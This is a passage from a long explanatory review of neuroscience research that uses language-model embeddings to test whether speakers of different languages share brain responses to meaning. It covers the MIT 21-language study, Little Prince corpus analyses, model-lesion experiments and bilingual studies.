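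It is also unclear how the MIT team measured similarity between languages. Guo and colleagues write that the study used no formal measure of distance, which seems to conflict with the conference paper's statement about syntax and phonology. They themselves use Grambank, a database of 195 yes-or-no grammatical features, such as whether a language marks case, and define the distance between two languages as the proportion of features on which they differ. The distance is 0.21 between English and French and 0.48 between English and Chinese.

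With this measure, Guo and colleagues found that models trained mostly on English predicted brain activity less well as a listener's language became less like English. The slope was −0.41 after adjusting for the amount of training data in each language. For multilingual models, it was −0.08, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Both results used the same brain recordings, so the difference came from the models.

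This matters for the MIT study because all its models were multilingual. If training on many languages smooths over grammatical differences in the embeddings, an encoding model can't pick up brain responses that depend on those differences. Grammar would then seem irrelevant to transfer even if it strongly affected brain responses. However, Guo and colleagues studied only three languages and treat the effect of distance as a pattern for larger studies to confirm.

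### Other things that translations share

Speech rate, already a concern for the transfer from English, could also matter within *Alice*. Narrators probably slow down and pause at similar points whatever language they read in. If speech rate explains the transfer, a predictor using only the number of words in each scan should do as well as one using embeddings. De Varda and colleagues do not report this comparison in the conference paper.

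Two details of the method count against speech rate as the explanation for the shared part. If the MIT team averaged the embeddings in each scan, as most teams do, the encoding model had little information about the rate, because an average doesn't directly show how many words went into it. The participants in Pereira2018 read silently, so transfer from their data also can't have relied on a narrator's pauses. But every sentence in that study stayed on the screen for the same time, so participants had to read longer sentences at a faster rate.

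Sentence length could explain some of the shared response. Fodor and colleagues cite several studies in which activity in the language network increased with sentence length, and in their own data, long sentences produced similar patterns of brain activity whatever they were about. A listener has more words to combine near the end of a long sentence than at the start. Translators often keep sentences intact, and embeddings contain information about position and punctuation, so a predictor could transfer this rise and fall in activity from one language to another. Controlling for word length does not remove the effect of sentence length.

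How predictable a word is poses a more serious problem. Researchers measure this as surprisal, where p is the probability of the word given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ p

The shared part might be the effort of processing unexpected words rather than their meaning. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. When a rabbit takes a watch out of its pocket, the watch is unexpected in every language, so listeners' brains might all work harder at that moment. The predictor would then transfer across languages even if the network's activity reflected only that effort.

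The MIT team's averaging makes this explanation more plausible. It gives one number for the whole network at each moment, which is a good way to detect how hard the network is working but a poor way to detect what it is processing. The frequency control removes some of the effect, since rare words are often unexpected, but it doesn't account for the surprisal of a common word like "watch", which comes from the context here.

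The comparison of language models provides some evidence against surprisal as the shared part, because skill at predicting the next word did not distinguish the models that transferred well. In *Open reviews*, Nastase suggested that this finding might make a more convincing argument than the team's focus on next-word prediction, though he worried that differences between the within-language and transfer tests had caused the contrast. The researchers could easily test surprisal directly by calculating it for every word in all 21 languages and checking how much the embeddings add to it.

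Attention could produce a similar result. If an exciting scene makes every listener more alert, activity will rise at the same points in all languages. Encoding models should then also work in brain areas that respond to effort and alertness in general. Guo and colleagues tested one such system, the multiple demand network, with recordings of *The Little Prince*. The correlations there were below 0.04 and not significant, compared with around 0.2 in the language areas. Alertness therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the models' accuracy, at least for that story. Transfer from isolated sentences is also evidence against it, because they have no plot to make listeners more alert.

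The effect of the participants' knowledge of English is difficult to assess. The speakers in Study I were fluent in English, and years of using it could have made their responses to their native languages more alike. If so, transfer should be stronger in people who know English better and weakest in those who know none. The English localizer adds to the problem by favouring tissue that responds to English. English seems unlikely to make a Tamil speaker process a Tamil story much as a Lithuanian speaker processes a Lithuanian one, but only scans of people without a common second language can settle this.

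### How much do simple features explain?

Researchers can test many of these explanations together with a method called variance partitioning. They fit one encoding model on the embeddings, another on the simple features, and a third on both. The part that only the embeddings explain is

R²(embeddings only) = R²(both) − R²(simple features)

Suppose the embeddings explain 5 percent of the variance in a recording, the simple features 3 percent, and both together 6 percent. The embeddings then add 3 percent that the simple features cannot explain. The simple features add 1 percent of their own, and the remaining 2 percent could come from either.

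In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (2025), Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues applied this method to Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, three models that process sound. *PLOS Computational Biology* published the study in October 2026. The brain data came from nine patients with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls and listened to a 30-minute podcast excerpt. The 1,268 usable electrodes recorded electrical activity directly, so the researchers could follow changes within a fraction of a second.

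The researchers described the podcast with six groups of features. Three covered its sound, including whether anyone was speaking. A fourth counted the speech sounds, and a fifth recorded each word's grammatical role. The sixth covered meaning, using GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions about every word, such as "Does the word/sentence involve an expression of personal values or beliefs?" GPT-4 answered each question for the word alone, with the preceding 1.5 seconds of speech, and with the preceding 3 seconds.

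Together, these features accounted for nearly all of what the speech models' early layers explained in the brain data, and for a large majority of what the later layers explained. From layer to layer, the models lost brain-relevant information about sound and gained information about meaning. Some of that meaning-related signal could not be explained by lower-level features, and it increased with model size and context length.

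The finding is that a short list of properties people can understand accounts for most of what a large, opaque model predicts. All the speech was English, from a single podcast, and the electrodes covered only parts of each brain. The "simple" features include grammar and meaning, so the result does not show that sound explains the match between models and brains. The language models in the MIT study also process text, so they have no direct access to loudness or melody.

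The same approach could make the claim about meaning more specific. GPT-4 can also answer the 56 questions about a Tamil or Lithuanian passage. If an encoding model fitted on the answers for 11 languages predicted brain activity in the twelfth, its weights would show which kinds of meaning carry over, for example whether activity rises when a passage is about people. This would be more informative than eliminating rival explanations one at a time, because new ones can always be proposed.

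The list of properties might be short. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Finn, 2026) compared LLM embeddings with three sets of brain recordings from people listening to speech. A space with only 1 to 3 percent as many dimensions predicted brain activity as well as the full embeddings did. For an embedding of 768 numbers, that would be 8 to 23 dimensions. The smaller space also worked for new participants and, less well, for other sets of recordings.

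The MIT predictor uses even less, because the brain data for each language form a single curve. The encoding model therefore has a single list of weights, which amounts to one direction in the space of embeddings. Two sentences get different predictions only if they differ along that direction. The direction could correspond to how vivid a scene is, how many people it involves or how surprising it is. All of these depend on meaning in some sense, but each is far less than the full meaning of a sentence.

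### Who did what to whom

For most people, understanding a sentence includes knowing who did what to whom. Stories are a poor test of whether brains and language models represent this in the same way, because different scenes also use different words. A model that encoded only which words occurred could still distinguish a scene about a tea party from one about a trial.

Fodor and colleagues designed 108 English sentences, in six sets of 18, to separate the two. In each set, they started with a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and changed it by adding details, replacing words or swapping roles. One swapped version was "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read every sentence four times in a powerful 7-tesla scanner and answered occasional questions to check that they were paying attention.

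The researchers used representational similarity analysis rather than fitting an encoding model. For each pair of sentences, they measured the similarity between the two patterns of brain activity and between the two embeddings, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A high correlation means that pairs of sentences with more similar embeddings also tend to produce more similar brain activity.

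The correlation can also be negative. A model based only on words would rate a sentence most similar to a version with swapped roles, less similar to one with added details, and least similar to one with a replaced word. If the order for brain responses, from most to least similar, were added details, replaced word and swapped roles, the rank correlation over these three pairs would be −0.5.

The table gives the average correlations for the 918 sentence pairs within the six sets. Sentences in the same set share many words. The brain scores are for the language network. The last column compares the same representations with similarity ratings from a separate group of 502 people.

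| Representation of the sentence | Correlation with the brain | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Language models, average of five | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of concepts and their relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word embeddings sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The language models matched the brain data better than the average of word embeddings did, but worse than the two representations that explicitly mark roles. They represented sentences with swapped roles as more similar than the brain did. In matching people's ratings, the language models also did better than the graph. When the researchers included all 5,778 pairs, most of which use different words, every representation correlated positively with the brain, and the language models did about as well as the word average. The *Alice* passages are more like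 this easier test, so the MIT team could have found strong transfer even if the encoding models used little beyond the words.

Fodor and colleagues stress that the result does not mean language models fail to understand roles. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar two sentences were, its answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.838, higher than any representation in the table. Information about roles is available to the model but has little influence on the overall similarity of the embeddings. The study is therefore a weaker challenge to encoding models than it first appears, because an encoding model could still give that information a large weight, whereas the similarity analysis treats all the numbers in an embedding alike.

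Other results make the brain scores hard to interpret. People's ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data, which is odd if the brain data reflect meaning. The researchers suggest that the tasks were too different, since the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. The graph representation also scored higher in the visual cortex than in the language network, although the visual cortex is unlikely to work out who did what to whom. The ranking of the four representations stayed the same when the researchers controlled for visual similarity. Even the best correlation is small, and all the sentences are short, English and similar in structure.

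The brain clearly keeps track of who performs an action and who receives it. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, describes a 2015 brain imaging study in which neighbouring parts of the left temporal cortex tracked these two roles separately. The MIT team's averaging would merge two such areas into one number, so the MIT study would probably miss a representation of roles even if speakers of all 21 languages shared it. The shared component is more likely to reflect the topic of a passage or the kinds of words in it than the relations between its characters.

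### Should shared meaning be strongest elsewhere?

In her earlier work, Fedorenko places general knowledge outside the language network, and Korean and Spanish speakers know much the same things about dogs. Nastase therefore asked in his review whether transfer should be even stronger in the areas that hold this knowledge. The MIT team's main analysis covers only the language network, so it doesn't test this, but Zada and colleagues found transfer outside that network.

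As a solution, Nastase proposed that multilingual models may discard most of what is specific to a language by their middle layers and keep a general representation of meaning. Zada (2025) makes the related point that the middle layers contain shared concepts more than shared grammar. An encoding model built on embeddings from these layers can predict only the part of the brain's response that relates to those concepts. Even if most of the language network's activity came from processing Turkish suffixes or Vietnamese tones, the encoding model would not predict that activity.

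A network can also respond to meaning without storing it. To understand "rabbit", a listener has to connect the sound of the word to knowledge about rabbits. If the language network makes this connection, its activity will depend partly on that knowledge, for instance on how many associations the word brings up. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the MIT result with Fedorenko's account.

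In Fodor and colleagues' brain maps, correlations with the models were generally high in the language network and intermediate in other areas that respond to language, such as the precuneus, deep in the back of the brain. The maps therefore do not suggest that sentence meaning is mainly represented outside the network. However, the sentences had no plot, and a long story might engage those other areas more.

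Some parts of the network might also respond more to form and others more to meaning. In Guo and colleagues' study, the effect of grammatical distance was 2.3 times as steep in a frontal area that researchers link to grammar as in the back of the temporal lobe, which they link to word meaning. That result comes from models trained mostly on English, and each slope is based on only three languages. Fodor and colleagues found the same pattern of results in every part of the network, with no obvious specialisation. The MIT team could look for such a division without new scans by comparing transfer scores across the five areas.

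### Same place, same information, same code

Headlines about the study tend to merge three increasingly strong claims. Two languages can use the same place in the brain, that place can represent the same information for both, and it can represent that information with the same code.

Suppose a patch of brain tissue has two voxels, A and B. In a Korean speaker, the word for "dog" activates only A and the word for "cat" only B. A Spanish speaker's brain could respond in any of these ways:

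| Response to *perro* (dog) | Response to *gato* (cat) | What the two brains have in common |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Place |
| B | A | Place and information |
| A | B | Place, information and code |

In the first row, the patch responds to both words but does not distinguish them. In the second, a researcher could tell from the scan which animal a Spanish speaker had heard, but using the Korean speaker's rule would give the wrong answer. The same rule works for both people only in the last row.

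The 2022 study of 45 languages established that language processing happens in the same place in the brain across languages, but a shared location does not guarantee that the brain represents those languages in the same way. For example, in people who speak both English and Spanish, the same part of the temporal lobe encodes different knowledge about the sounds of each language, according to *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe*.

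Embeddings from one model predict brain activity in every language when each language has its own weights, which is evidence that the brain represents the same information across languages. Weights fitted in some languages also predict activity in others, which suggests that the brain encodes this information in a similar way. In that sense, the MIT study provides evidence for a common code, and it is the first to do so for so many languages.

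The code is very coarse, however, because the MIT team averaged all the voxels. In the example above, averaging A and B would make all three Spanish speakers look identical. The headline of the MIT release, "One common neural code", suggests that detailed patterns of activity correspond, but the study did not test this.

Detailed patterns may well differ between languages. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* describes a 2026 study of the hippocampus and quotes a researcher as saying that the brain does not seem to use "one-to-one translation cells". In the study, the relations between concepts stayed the same across a person's two languages. That resembles the second row of the table more than the third. It is also compatible with the MIT result, because averages can match even when the detailed patterns differ.

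Even an identical code would not show how the brain arrives at it. Murphy (2026) makes this argument in *No country for old linguists*, a reply to a paper by Nastase and others on what language models can teach neuroscientists. Murphy accepts that a match between models and brains can narrow down theories of how the brain works, but argues that it can't identify the mechanism. In MIT's release, Veerakone writes that large language models "interpret language much like the human brain", but the 21-language study compares what models and brains respond to, and two systems can respond to the same things while processing language in very different ways.

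## Do other studies comparing speakers of different languages agree?

Several other teams have compared speakers of different languages and found that people respond similarly to the same content whichever language they hear it in. Their results agree less on how much of the response depends on the language. Four of the studies use recordings of the same 112 people, so together they provide less evidence than four studies of different people would.

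### One story in English and Russian

The most direct comparison, which needs no language model, is *Not Lost in Translation* (Honey, Thompson and colleagues, 2012). The researchers played an 11-minute story to nine native Russian speakers and nine native English speakers who knew no Russian. A Russian woman told the story, about her own life, without rehearsing it. She then wrote an English translation, which an American man recorded. The researchers lined up the starts of the sentences so that both groups heard each part of the story at the same point in the recording.

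For each voxel, they correlated the activity of each person in one group, xⱼ, with the average activity of the other group, ȳ. They then averaged the results over the N people:

R = (1/N) × Σ corr(xⱼ, ȳ)

R is high when listeners' brain activity rises and falls at the same points in the story. English speakers hearing the story in English and Russian speakers hearing it in Russian responded alike in a large part of the brain, from just outside the early auditory areas through the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. Responses matched nearly as closely between the groups as within each group.

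Rhythm could explain some of this similarity, since the sentences began at the same time in both recordings. But the English speakers also listened to the Russian recording, which they couldn't understand, and their responses matched the Russian speakers' only in early auditory areas. This suggests that rhythm and tone of voice alone do not make the higher areas respond alike. The researchers also removed the part of the brain signal that followed the loudness of the two recordings.

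This control accounts for sound better than for sentence structure, because a person who doesn't know Russian cannot combine its words into sentences. If activity rises towards the end of every sentence that a listener understands, the two groups' curves will partly match regardless of what the sentences are about. All the Russian speakers also knew English, but the researchers used only their responses to the Russian version, which the speakers heard first.

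### What a shared story can show

When the same story is told in two languages, each moment in one version has a counterpart in the other. But listeners share more than the meaning of the sentences, since they may also picture the same scenes, feel tense at the same points and focus more on the same characters. In Honey and colleagues' study, the areas that responded reliably included the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex, which the researchers link to narrative and social content rather than to language itself.

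In *Found in Translation*, Dehghani and colleagues (2017) set out to study how the brain represents the overall meaning of a narrative, beyond its words and sentences. They gave native speakers of English, Mandarin and Farsi the same stories in their native languages. They used a language-processing technique to represent the stories as numbers, and decoded stories from brain activity across languages. Decoding works out the text from brain activity, which is the reverse of what an encoding model does.

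According to Language Magazine, a team led by Carnegie Mellon University studied brain responses to single sentences, which have little plot. The team trained an algorithm on the relationship between sentence meaning and brain activity in English, then used it to recognise the meaning of Portuguese sentences from brain activity. This is close to the MIT test of cross-language transfer, but it covered only two languages, both Indo-European.

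Zinszer (2016) studied single words, using a method called structural alignment to match them between separate groups of Chinese and English speakers. If "dog" and "cat" produce similar brain activity in English speakers and "hammer" produces something quite different, the method looks for Chinese words whose responses are related in the same way. It could succeed even if the two groups had different activity patterns for every word, so it tests whether they share the relations between concepts, not whether they share the patterns themselves.

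Groups that speak different languages also differ in other ways. *Processing of an Audiobook in the Human Brain* reports that responses to an audiobook were more alike among listeners with a Finnish family background in some brain areas, and among those with a Russian background in others. The translation matters too. In *Differential brain mechanisms during reading human vs. machine translated fiction and news*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019) scanned people reading English articles translated into Mandarin, some by human experts and some by Google Translate, to find areas sensitive to the style of translation. Culture and translation could make two language groups look more different than language alone would, so they are a problem for claims about differences but not a good explanation of similarities.

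### *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese and French

Most of the recent work relies on one public collection of brain scans. *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus* (Li, Bhattasali and colleagues, 2022) describes the scans, which show 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The audiobooks last 94 to 99 minutes and are split into nine parts of about 10 minutes.

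Zada and colleagues used this collection to compare both language models and brains. They split or joined sentences by hand until the three versions had 1,649 matching units. They then computed embeddings with three BERT models, each trained on a single language. The models share a design but no parameters, so the researchers looked for a rotation Q that brings the embeddings of the Chinese sentences, A, as close as possible to those of the English sentences, B:

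minimise ‖AQ − B‖², with Q′Q = I

The condition Q′Q = I preserves the distances and angles between sentences, so Q can turn the whole arrangement but can't stretch it to make the languages fit. The researchers found Q from half the sentences and tested it on the other half. After they subtracted the score of untrained models, the correlation between languages averaged 0.115 over all layers and language pairs, rising from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the late-middle layers. The match is modest, but training on separate languages produced it without any translated text.

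In their main brain analysis, which did not need the rotation, Zada and colleagues fitted an encoding model to one English speaker's responses, using English embeddings and eight of the nine parts of the book. They used the model to predict that person's responses to the ninth part, then compared the prediction with the average response of the French or Chinese speakers to the same sentences. The prediction also matched these groups' responses.

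Unlike the encoding model in the MIT test, the model here never receives text in the new language, so the comparison works only because each English sentence has a matching French one. But the researchers also ran a test like MIT's, using the multilingual model mBERT. They fitted weights on English, applied them to the Chinese or French embeddings, scan by scan, and got very similar results. This supports the central MIT finding with different listeners and a different book.

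The test on *The Little Prince* also avoids a possible problem with the *Alice* tests, which may have used scenes that the encoding model had already been fitted on in other languages. The part of *The Little Prince* used for testing was always new to the model.

Two alternatives to meaning also become less likely explanations for the match. Speech rate can't explain much of it, because the researchers removed the effects of word rate, syllable rate, loudness, sudden changes in sound, head movement and the number of scans in each sentence before the main comparison. A rise in activity over the course of each sentence can't explain much of it either, because they averaged all the scans within a sentence into one value. They did not control for surprisal, which could still account for part of the result.

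### Where transfer works

Because each group was large, Zada and colleagues could map transfer voxel by voxel. Transfer worked in the temporal, frontal and parietal areas that process language, and also in the default mode network, which helps people follow a narrative. The main MIT analysis excludes that network.

The map of scores between languages correlated at 0.974 with the map of scores within languages, so the same areas scored well in both tests. This does not mean that 97 percent of the response is shared, because the correlation would be just as high if every score between languages were half the corresponding score within languages.

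The scores were only slightly lower between languages than within them, with significant differences in the early auditory cortex and the superior temporal gyrus. This comparison is fairer than the one between MIT's 0.23 and 0.22, because both the within-language and between-language tests compared a prediction with other people's brain activity. The small gap suggests that most of what these models can predict is common to the three languages. However, averaging over sentences favours that conclusion, because word order and word endings vary mainly within a sentence.

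Some of what transfers between languages is sound rather than meaning. Zada and colleagues also used Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. Its embeddings of the audio predicted activity in the early auditory cortex across languages, while its embeddings of the text did better in frontal and temporo-parietal areas. English, French and Chinese share 19 of the 63 sounds the researchers counted. Nature Asia's *Speech perception is not lost in translation* (2025) likewise describes research in which the brain responded similarly to the sounds of familiar and unfamiliar languages.

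The two designs have nearly opposite strengths:

| | MIT study | Zada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 21, from seven families | 3, from two families |
| People per language | 2 to 3 on average | 28 to 49 |
| Listening time per person | About 4.5 minutes | 94 to 99 minutes |
| Brain response predicted | One average for the language network | Each voxel separately |
| Material | *Alice* and other passages | One book |

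In total, the *Little Prince* listeners spent about 180 hours hearing the story, compared with about four hours for the MIT participants. At the noise level assumed earlier for the *Alice* recordings, averaging 28 listeners instead of two would raise the noise ceiling from 0.38 to 0.84.

Zada and colleagues therefore have better evidence on how closely and where the responses match, but little on whether the match extends to Tamil, Turkish or Arabic. Their choice of book may also make languages look more alike. As they point out, *The Little Prince* uses fairly simple language, and its translators set out to preserve its meaning.

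Three studies from 2026 reuse these recordings. They can show whether a result depends on the choice of language model, but not whether it holds for other people or another story. Each language group was also scanned at a different site, and the French group was in a different make of scanner, so any difference these studies find between French and Chinese speakers could come from the equipment.

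### Do related languages share more?

The MIT team found no evidence that similarity in grammar affects transfer, but Zada and colleagues found an effect of similarity between languages. Without scanning any more people, they had GPT-4o translate the English text of *The Little Prince* into 55 more languages, for a total of 58 from 14 families. In mBERT's middle layer, the translations clustered by family, with Germanic, Romance, Balto-Slavic and Indo-Iranian groups.

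The researchers then fitted encoding models on the listeners' own languages and tested them with embeddings of each translation. For an English speaker, they might use German or Arabic embeddings of the sentences the person had heard in English. Languages whose embeddings were closer to the listener's own gave better predictions, with a correlation of 0.869 for English speakers and 0.786 for French speakers. For Chinese speakers, the embeddings closest to Chinese had no clear advantage.

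The brain data stayed the same, so this result is mostly about mBERT. An encoding model fitted on English embeddings should predict brain responses better from German ones if mBERT places German near English, regardless of how a German speaker's brain responds. Translating everything from English may have strengthened the pattern.

Guo and colleagues tested transfer between the three groups of real listeners. The table gives the average correlations for the multilingual model XLM-R. The percentages compare each transfer score with the within-language score for the language being tested.

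| Fitted on | Tested on English | Tested on Chinese | Tested on French |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.208 | 0.109 (57%) | 0.151 (77%) |
| Chinese | 0.118 (57%) | 0.191 | 0.102 (52%) |
| French | 0.138 (66%) | 0.098 (51%) | 0.197 |

Transfer between languages lowered scores much more in Guo and colleagues' study than in Zada and colleagues', although the participants were the same. This is probably because Guo and colleagues fitted and tested each within-language encoding model on the same person, while transfer always involves new people. Individual voxels correspond poorly between brains, so scores would fall even if a model were transferred between two English speakers.

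Testing new people can't explain why English and French transfer better to each other than either does to Chinese. Chinese listeners' brains may differ more from those of English and French listeners, or XLM-R may represent English and French more similarly to each other than to Chinese. Only one pair of the three languages is related, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

A further comparison shows how strongly the choice of model can affect such results. Guo and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text is about 90 percent English, with Baichuan2-7B, whose training text is roughly 55 percent Chinese. The two have the same size and design. These are their within-language scores as a share of the noise ceiling:

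| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B (mostly English) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B (mostly Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA-2 matches English speakers' brain responses better than Chinese speakers', while Baichuan2 matches Chinese speakers' better. Testing only LLaMA-2 might have led researchers to conclude that Chinese speakers' brains work less like language models than English speakers' do. Researchers can therefore infer little about a language's speakers from a low score until they have tried a model with enough training in that language.

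The paper's title says that alignment tracks training data, "not typology" (a language's grammatical type), but the results are less absolute. The correlation between a language's share of the training data and brain prediction had a size of 0.47 after adjusting for grammatical distance. The correlation between grammatical distance and brain prediction had a size of 0.34 after adjusting for training data. Training data had the stronger correlation, but neither figure is precise with only three languages.

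### What happens when researchers damage a model?

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues removed parts of a model to see which ones brain prediction depends on. They used six models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese or French and scored the importance of every parameter θ for each language L:

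importance = |θ| × Σ |∂Loss_L/∂θ|

Each parameter's score is a sum over the training steps, and it is high if the parameter is large and small changes to it would strongly affect the model's errors. The researchers added up each parameter's scores for the three languages and called the top 1 percent the shared core. When they set these parameters to zero, the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by 60.32 percent on average.

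This doesn't show how much of the brain's response is common to all languages, because the damage was too severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is far below 3.8 million. The damaged model therefore predicted text worse than uniform guessing would, and it would be surprising if its embeddings still predicted brain responses well.

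Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compared the damaged models with models that had lost randomly chosen parameters. They also found that the losses from removing the core were concentrated in language areas. They say neither check fully solves the problem, and they suggest comparing lesions that harm a model's language ability equally but remove different parameters.

The core can also include parameters that only one language uses, because it is defined by total importance across languages. Suppose one parameter has an importance of 9 for English and 0 for the other two languages, while another has 2 for each of the three. The first has the higher total, 9 against 6. About 40 percent of the original correlation remained after the lesion, perhaps because even a broken model's embeddings still record simple things such as which words occur.

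The researchers also removed the 1 percent of parameters whose importance was most specific to one language. These lesions did much less damage. In Mistral-8B, they reduced the accuracy of brain predictions most for native speakers of the matching language. The English lesion affected predictions for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and the French lesion affected predictions for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

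Cui and colleagues conclude that a shared system handles most language processing, with smaller specialisations for each language. This describes the models well, but the evidence that it applies to the brain is weaker. Removing a model's information about French should make its French embeddings worse, and worse embeddings predict French listeners' brain responses less well even if their brains process French exactly as other brains process Chinese.

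### Word meaning or sentence meaning?

A shared response to meaning could come mostly from individual words. Yang, He and colleagues tested this in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They divided the brain into 416 regions and predicted activity in each with mBERT and with FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed embedding.

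Both methods predicted activity in all three languages, and mBERT did so in many of the same regions. But FastText did at least as well, with a slightly higher average in every language. If context contributed a great deal, mBERT should have done clearly better.

Yang and colleagues found some effect of context when they compared mBERT's last layer with its starting embeddings, which ignore context. In English, the last layer explained brain activity that the starting embeddings did not in 46 of the 416 regions, while the starting embeddings added nothing in any region. Their design may understate the effect of context, because they gave mBERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, whereas Zada and colleagues gave it as many as 512 tokens. *The Little Prince* also has a simple plot, which probably needs less context than most novels.

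The overlap between languages is weaker evidence than transfer, because Yang and colleagues fitted separate weights for each language. The scores were also highest in the primary auditory cortex, which is odd for a text model if they mainly reflect meaning. Word timing may partly explain this, but a version of the English analysis that averaged the words within each scan, which hides how many there were, gave similar maps.

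The result suggests that "shared meaning" may consist largely of individual concepts. A listener's response to a scene with a fox and a rose, for example, may depend mostly on the concepts of foxes and roses, and less on what the sentences say about them.

### Climate and differences in word meaning

Even single words don't mean exactly the same thing in every language. Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, compared 1,016 concepts in 53 languages from ten families. They scored each word on 13 aspects of experience, including colour, smell, touch, number and emotion, by measuring how close its embedding was to those of words for each aspect. One of the 13 scores for "rose", for example, shows how strongly the word is associated with colour words in the same language. Because each word is compared with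 reference words from its own language, the embeddings don't need a shared coordinate system.

Languages were more similar on this 13-aspect description than on the relations between each word and all the others, with average correlations between two languages of about 0.56 and 0.40, respectively. The 13 aspects also did better than nearly all of the 10,000 random groupings of words the researchers tried.

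They then asked why some pairs of languages differ more than others. For the 29 languages with complete data, they compared differences in meaning with differences in climate, culture, geographic location and linguistic history. Climate had the largest effect, with a standardised coefficient of 0.28, followed by linguistic history at 0.22. A coefficient of 0.28 means that, with the other factors held equal, an increase of one standard deviation in climatic distance goes with an increase of 0.28 standard deviations in semantic distance. Words in languages from colder regions tended to have stronger associations with emotion and touch, while words in languages from tropical regions tended to have stronger associations with smell and social life.

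Fu and colleagues suggest that climate shapes what people see and feel, and so what their words mean. That is plausible, but climate also affects farming, housing and much else that people talk about, and a correlation between languages can't separate these causes.

People's own judgments gave a better idea of how large the differences were. The researchers asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 concepts on the 13 aspects. A pattern common to all participants accounted for 66 percent of the variance in their ratings, and differences between languages accounted for only 4 percent. Climate again predicted which languages differed, but with eight languages there were only 28 pairs to compare.

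The brain evidence is more tentative. Fu and colleagues reused scans of 86 people from the collection behind the 2022 study of 45 languages. That collection also supplied 12 of the languages in the MIT study. They compared each person's responses to intact and degraded speech in 12 language areas. In one of them, the right anterior temporal lobe, speakers of languages with more similar word meanings had more similar activity. Climate had a coefficient of 0.12 in that area, based on 25 languages.

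The climate data describe the places where the languages are spoken, but the researchers who collected the scans recruited the participants in the United States. There were only about two people per language, and comparing intact with degraded speech can't isolate word meaning. Fu and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory and say it needs repeating with larger groups.

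## What do bilingual people show about what languages share?

When researchers compare Korean speakers with Spanish speakers, they compare different people as well as different languages. Studying bilinguals avoids this problem because the same person hears or reads both languages. Several studies published in 2026 tested people who speak two or three languages, using methods from single-neuron recordings to whole-brain scans. They found shared representations of grammar as well as meaning. They also found that the relations between meanings can be the same in two languages even when the patterns of brain activity differ.

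### Why test both languages in one person?

The main advantage of studying bilingual people is that researchers can compare languages in more detail. Voxels don't match up exactly between people, but in a bilingual person, researchers can compare what the same voxel responds to in English and in Chinese. Chen (2024), in *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System*, argues that earlier studies may have exaggerated the differences between languages because they used different people for each one.

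The drawback of studying bilingual people is that their two languages affect each other. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lexical Representations of the Native and Second Languages During L2 Word Reading* the hypothesis that a bilingual person who reads in one language also activates words from the other. Marian and Hayakawa (2025) argue in *Consequences of bilingual language coactivation for higher order cognition* that activating both languages changes attention, memory and how people group concepts by meaning.

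If a bilingual person hears *perro* and the English word "dog" becomes active too, the brain's responses to the two words would look alike, even if people who speak only Spanish and people who speak only English respond quite differently. Learning could have a similar effect, because someone who starts English at age ten probably attaches many new words to meanings they already know from their first language.

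Studies of bilingual people are better for finding differences between languages than for proving similarities. When one person's brain responds differently to two languages, differences between individuals can't explain the result. Similar responses, however, may occur only because the person knows both languages.

### The same stories in English and Chinese

In the Gallant Lab paper *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (*PNAS*, 2026), Catherine Chen and colleagues studied six English–Chinese bilinguals and concluded that the brain's representations of meaning are largely shared, with finer differences that depend on the language. The figures given here come from an earlier version of the study in Chen's dissertation, so the published numbers may differ.

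All six participants were native Chinese speakers who had started learning English between the ages of 2 and 11. They read 11 true stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, an American storytelling programme, in English and in a professional Chinese translation. The reading took more than two hours in each language. The words appeared on a screen one at a time, each for as long as a speaker had taken to say it.

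The researchers fitted an encoding model for each voxel, person and language on ten stories and tested it on the eleventh. They used FastText embeddings, with the English and Chinese versions aligned by a rotation. They also removed the effects of simpler properties, such as the number of words, their sounds and their appearance on the screen.

Weights fitted on responses to either English or Chinese predicted responses to the other language across large parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. The researchers tested this voxel by voxel, on a story they had not used for fitting in either language.

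To see what the voxels responded to, Chen sorted them into five groups by their weights. The groups corresponded roughly to family, communication, thinking, places, and numbers and names. After averaging over participants, 81 percent of the well-predicted points on the brain's surface fell into the same group in both languages, and in each individual more than 70 percent did.

A voxel can stay in the same group and still change its preferences slightly. Chen measured this by dividing each voxel's list of weights in each language by its length and subtracting one result from the other:

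shift = β_English / ‖β_English‖ − β_Chinese / ‖β_Chinese‖

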